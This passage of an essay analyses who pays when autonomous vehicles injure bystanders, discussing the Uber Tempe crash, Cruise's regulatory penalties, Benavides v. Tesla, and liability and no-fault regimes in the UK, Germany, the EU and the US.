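Negligence, product liability and keeper's liability can all compensate the bystander. Criminal fines and regulatory penalties normally go to the state.

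In a negligence or product claim, the court must decide whether the car's moral decision rule was reasonable. Under keeper's liability, a bystander only has to show that the car injured her, so she can receive compensation without anyone deciding whether the car should have swerved.

### The risk-utility test

An order in *Benavides v. Tesla* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without that design.

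Uber's rule against braking hard when this could only soften a crash is a good example for the second test. No court judged the rule, because Uber quickly settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Uber was testing the car, not selling it, so the family's claim would more likely have been for negligence, which involves similar weighing. Suppose instead that a manufacturer had sold cars with the same emergency rules.

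The family first has to describe an alternative design. It could propose Uber's later rules, which dropped the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and raised the jerk limit.

The court then compares the two designs. Suppose that over a billion miles, the manufacturer's cars hit ten pedestrians they can't avoid. The current design hits them at 39 mph, which kills 40 percent, and the alternative hits them at 24 mph, which kills 10 percent, so the alternative saves three lives. It also causes 2,000 more needless hard stops, and one such stop in 2,000 kills somebody in a rear-end crash. These figures are invented, but the parties would argue about figures like them. Because the alternative prevents three deaths and causes one, the family should win this part of the case. The manufacturer would have to show at least 6,000 extra needless stops to make the designs equal.

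The family must also prove that the alternative would probably have saved this particular person. If 40 percent of people die at one speed and 10 percent at a lower one, the lower speed would have saved three out of every four people who died at the higher speed, assuming nobody who would survive the faster impact would die in the slower one. The impact speeds below are the earlier estimates for Tempe, and the chances of death are invented.

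| Emergency rules | Speed at impact | Chance of death | Chance of saving someone who died at 39 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's original rules | 39 mph | 40% | – |
| Allow braking to soften the crash | 37 mph | 35% | 13% |
| Also remove the pause | 35 mph | 30% | 25% |
| Also raise the jerk limit | 24 mph | 10% | 75% |

Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, and only the last row meets that standard. A family that challenged only the rule against softening a crash would lose, even if the court agreed that the rule was indefensible. It would have to challenge all three rules together, which would require obtaining the internal documents that describe them.

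Finally, the family has to show that the alternative was feasible when the manufacturer made the car. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of a defect, though they may admit it if the manufacturer denies that the repair was possible. In Uber's case, Volvo's emergency braking would have been better evidence because it was already in the car. Uber could have replied that its radar and Volvo's interfered with each other, and the two sides would then have argued over whether engineers could reasonably have fixed that.

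### A deliberate and contested trade-off

The test works less well for the AV that spared three people in a stalled car by swerving into the bystander. Her alternative design is a car that stays in its lane, which would have spared her but injured the other three. If the court adds up injuries, she loses. But adding up injuries is harm minimisation, the theory she disputes, so the court's choice of method would settle the moral question. If the car had stayed in its lane, the three people could have used the same test to argue that it should have swerved.

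A jury could give extra weight to the fact that the bystander was safe until the car swerved, but no statute or precedent specifies how much. If the jury finds the arguments evenly balanced, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In Florida, the claimant has to prove that the design was defective, so the bystander would lose. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so the bystander would win on the same evidence.

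New technology makes a claimant's task harder still because, as the Daily Journal points out, she may struggle to show that a safer, feasible design existed when the car was made. The consumer-expectations test avoids that problem, but the conflicting answers in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that ordinary people have no settled expectation of what a car should do in a dilemma.

The bystander has a better chance if she challenges the car's speed. Driving at 45 km/h instead of 50 would have added about four seconds on a 500-metre street. If the lower speed would also have let the car stop in time, sparing all four people, a court can call the higher speed unreasonable without choosing between moral theories.

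She might also argue that the company injured her intentionally. In American law, people can intend a harm if they know it is substantially certain to result from their actions, and a company with a large fleet may be almost certain that its rule will injure someone each year. Courts are usually reluctant to treat such statistical knowledge as intent, because most makers of cars and ladders also know that their products will injure someone.

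A written trade-off can still be damaging in front of a jury. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, after evidence that managers had put off safety improvements to save money. The jury had awarded $125 million before the trial judge reduced it. A developer could conclude that writing nothing down is safer, and then nobody could review its rules. Courts could discourage this by treating published, reviewed trade-offs as evidence of care and concealed ones as evidence of recklessness.

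### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the operator, who was in the driver's seat. The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County for a charging decision. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai's county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019) but gave no reasons. The county attorney returned the operator's case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert determine what the operator would or should have seen.

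Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). If she completed probation, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanor.

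It is easier to prove that one person was looking away than that one engineer was criminally careless in choosing a threshold, so criminal law is a poor way to address a bad design rule.

### The penalties against Cruise

Cruise paid penalties for what it failed to disclose, not for the rule that made its car pull over with a woman underneath.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise employees tried to show NHTSA a video the morning after the crash, but the part that showed the dragging did not play. Cruise submitted a written report that afternoon that left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA a full copy of the video the same day, but its second report, ten days after the crash, still didn't mention the dragging. Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's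 Report)* that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report only after its parent company, General Motors, urged it to.

| Date | Penalty | Imposed or agreed by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $112,500 | California's utilities regulator | Withholding information for 15 days |
| September 2024 | $1.5 million | NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | $500,000 | Federal prosecutors | Submitting a false report |

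The penalties against Cruise totalled about $2.1 million. The company first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. The commission then issued a ruling asking why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Carrier Management reports was the maximum penalty. NHTSA also required a plan for better crash reporting. Federal prosecutors deferred the criminal case for three years on condition that Cruise introduce a safety compliance programme.

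These penalties give companies a good reason to report crashes honestly, and regulators need honest reports to find bad rules. But a company could have avoided all of the penalties by reporting everything on the first day, without changing how its cars behaved after a collision.

None of the money compensated the injured woman. She would also have had trouble claiming from everyone responsible, because the driver who hit her first fled, as Smith points out. California law partly protects people in her position, since one defendant may have to pay all of a victim's economic losses but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a victim has $1 million in medical costs and lost wages and $2 million in damages for pain and suffering, and the AV company is 30 percent at fault. The company could have to pay $1.6 million, and the other $1.4 million would have to come from the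 driver, if found, or from the victim's own insurance.

### The verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* produced a far larger sum, but it concerned driver assistance, not an AV. Tesla's Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it at all times.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the case as the first of its kind in which the victim was not in the Tesla.

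In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. McGee had already settled. According to Michigan Public (2025), the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla argued that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation. The claimants said the limit was based on the full amount.

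| Millions of dollars | Limit based on Tesla's share | Limit based on all compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's share of compensation | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Limit on punitive damages | 127.7 | 387 |
| Punitive damages payable | 127.7 | 200 |
| Total | 170.3 | 242.6 |

In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

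The claimants proposed three alternative designs: software limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla and criticises these designs.

Braking for hazards outside the lane involves a moral trade-off. Tesla said its emergency braking was built only for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, so it was never meant to protect people like Benavides and Angulo. The Chamber, defending Tesla, argued that broader braking would have caused more stops for nonexistent hazards, endangering the people behind. Tesla also said that McGee had overridden the speed control by pressing the accelerator, and that the car would then display a warning that it would not brake. The two sides disputed whether he had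 disabled those functions.

The other two designs require no choice between victims. The claimants' expert said that General Motors and Ford limited their systems to controlled highways, and the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla before the crash. Tesla replied that the comparison was unfair because only General Motors could impose these limits in 2019, and General Motors' system was for hands-off driving. The verdict is therefore little evidence of how a jury would treat a contested rule, because jurors could find against Tesla without deciding whose safety mattered more.

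The case is also an uncertain guide to how much an AV maker might owe. A manufacturer whose car does all the driving can't ask the jury to assign two-thirds of the responsibility to an inattentive driver. If the compensation were the same and nobody else were at fault, it would owe $129 million before any punitive damages. It also couldn't rely much on warnings to the owner, since a pedestrian wouldn't have seen them.

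### Liability rules in December 2026

| Place | Who normally compensates an injured bystander | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The vehicle's insurer | The authorised self-driving entity, a company approved by the government |
| Germany | The keeper, through compulsory insurance | The keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer, who have separate duties |
| EU, under the new product rules | The manufacturer, if the product is defective | The manufacturer and some others in the supply chain |
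| United States | Whoever is liable under state law | The manufacturer under federal safety law, and others under state law |

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and can seek the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a company called the authorised self-driving entity, which must ensure that the car continues to meet the conditions of its approval and can be fined or lose its authorisation. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most offences arising from how the car drives itself. A licensed operator takes on duties for journeys with no one in that seat.

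The 2024 act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, so British prosecutors could charge a company that behaved as Cruise did. The government plans to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

In Germany, the keeper of an AV is liable for deaths and injuries without proof of fault, up to €10 million per event, twice the limit for an ordinary car. The keeper must maintain the vehicle, arrange technical supervision and buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. The technical supervisor must be able to switch off the car's driving system and is generally liable only for carelessness. The bystander could therefore recover her losses from the keeper's insurer even if everyone had followed the law.

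The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, while the previous directive still covers older products. The new directive treats software as a product, whether or not it is built into a car, and covers defects that a later update introduces while the manufacturer controls the software. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. This could help a family that must see three emergency rules before it can challenge any of them.

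The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have helped claimants prove negligence by presuming, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so someone suing a careless fleet operator instead of the manufacturer still has to rely on national law.

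In the United States, federal law governs vehicle safety and recalls, while state law governs most compensation claims. California requires AV companies to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. Since July 2026, its police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Traffic rules were written for cars with a driver to ticket, and the notice gives police a way to respond when there isn't one, though it is not itself a fine.

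### Whether compliance should protect the maker

If an authority has approved the rule that made an AV swerve, the best argument for protecting the car's maker from liability is that juries could otherwise impose contradictory duties. One jury could punish the company because its car swerved into a bystander, and another because its car stayed in its lane and hit three people. A public body that held hearings has a better claim than either jury to choose between those duties.

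The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that jurors judge old designs with hindsight, and that engineers and safety regulators should oversee reasonable design choices. It also warns that companies may drop safety features to avoid being sued for not adding more. This risk is real, but the Chamber represents businesses that would benefit from weaker liability.

However, complete protection from liability for a company that complies with an approved rule would leave bystanders to pay for injuries the rule caused. It would also weaken the company's reason to improve the rule. Suppose a better version would prevent 30 injuries a year and cost $2 million a year to maintain. If the company owes $200,000 for each injury, the new version would save it $6 million a year in damages. With complete protection, the company would owe no damages under either version, so it would spend the $2 million without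 saving anything.

Current law gives limited weight to compliance with standards. American vehicle safety law expressly states that meeting a federal standard does not remove liability under common law, the law made by courts. The court in *Benavides* treated compliance with industry standards as evidence, but not proof, that a product was not defective. Florida has a stronger rule for relevant government standards. If a product complies with them, courts presume it is not defective unless the claimant shows otherwise. In the EU, a manufacturer has a defence if the defect resulted from following a legal requirement. That should protect a company if the law dictated its decision rule, but probably not if the company chose the rule from several the law allowed.

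Punitive damages are a separate question. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), which the Chamber cites, a Florida appeals court refused to allow them because Autopilot met industry and regulatory standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misuse, but the jury in *Benavides* awarded them.

The most reasonable arrangement would treat punishment and compensation differently. A company that disclosed its tests and followed an approved rule should not face punitive damages or prosecution for the trade-off the authority approved. It should lose this protection if it learns that the rule does more harm than it reported and fails to tell the authority. Even while protected, the company should help compensate the bystander. If the law gave it no choice of rule, the state should pay part of the compensation.

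This arrangement would require an authority that examines the rule. No federal agency in the United States has to do this, so a general compliance defence there could protect a company because its vehicles' lights and brakes passed their tests.

### No-fault compensation

Under a no-fault scheme, the bystander would only have to show that an AV injured her. New Zealand has had such a scheme for nearly every kind of accidental injury since 1974, and in return it bars most lawsuits for compensation. The United States has a narrower scheme for injuries from certain vaccines, funded by a tax on each dose. The vaccine scheme is a close parallel to the AV case, as the German Ethics Commission's comparison with vaccination suggests.

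The vaccine scheme also shows that injured people may have to give up some legal claims. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars claims that a covered vaccine's design was defective. Manufacturers therefore face less legal risk if they keep an older design, and more of the pressure to improve it has to come from regulators.

An AV scheme could preserve that pressure if each company paid for the injuries its own cars caused. Suppose two companies each drive 100 million miles a year, one injures 20 people and the other 40, and each injury costs $300,000. If they divide the total cost by miles driven, each pays $9 million. If the more dangerous company halved its injuries, the scheme would save $6 million, but the company's own payment would fall by only $3 million. It would have no financial reason to make that improvement if it cost $4 million. If the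 company paid for its own cars' injuries instead, it would save the full $6 million.

The bystander would still need more than money. Litigation against Tesla revealed an internal survey in which nearly 7 percent of respondents thought "Autopilot" meant that the car could drive itself. A compensation scheme that paid quickly and closed the case could leave such evidence hidden. The scheme would need investigators who could demand a car's logs and thresholds and publish what they found. The bystander should also keep the right to sue a company that had concealed what its rule would do to her.
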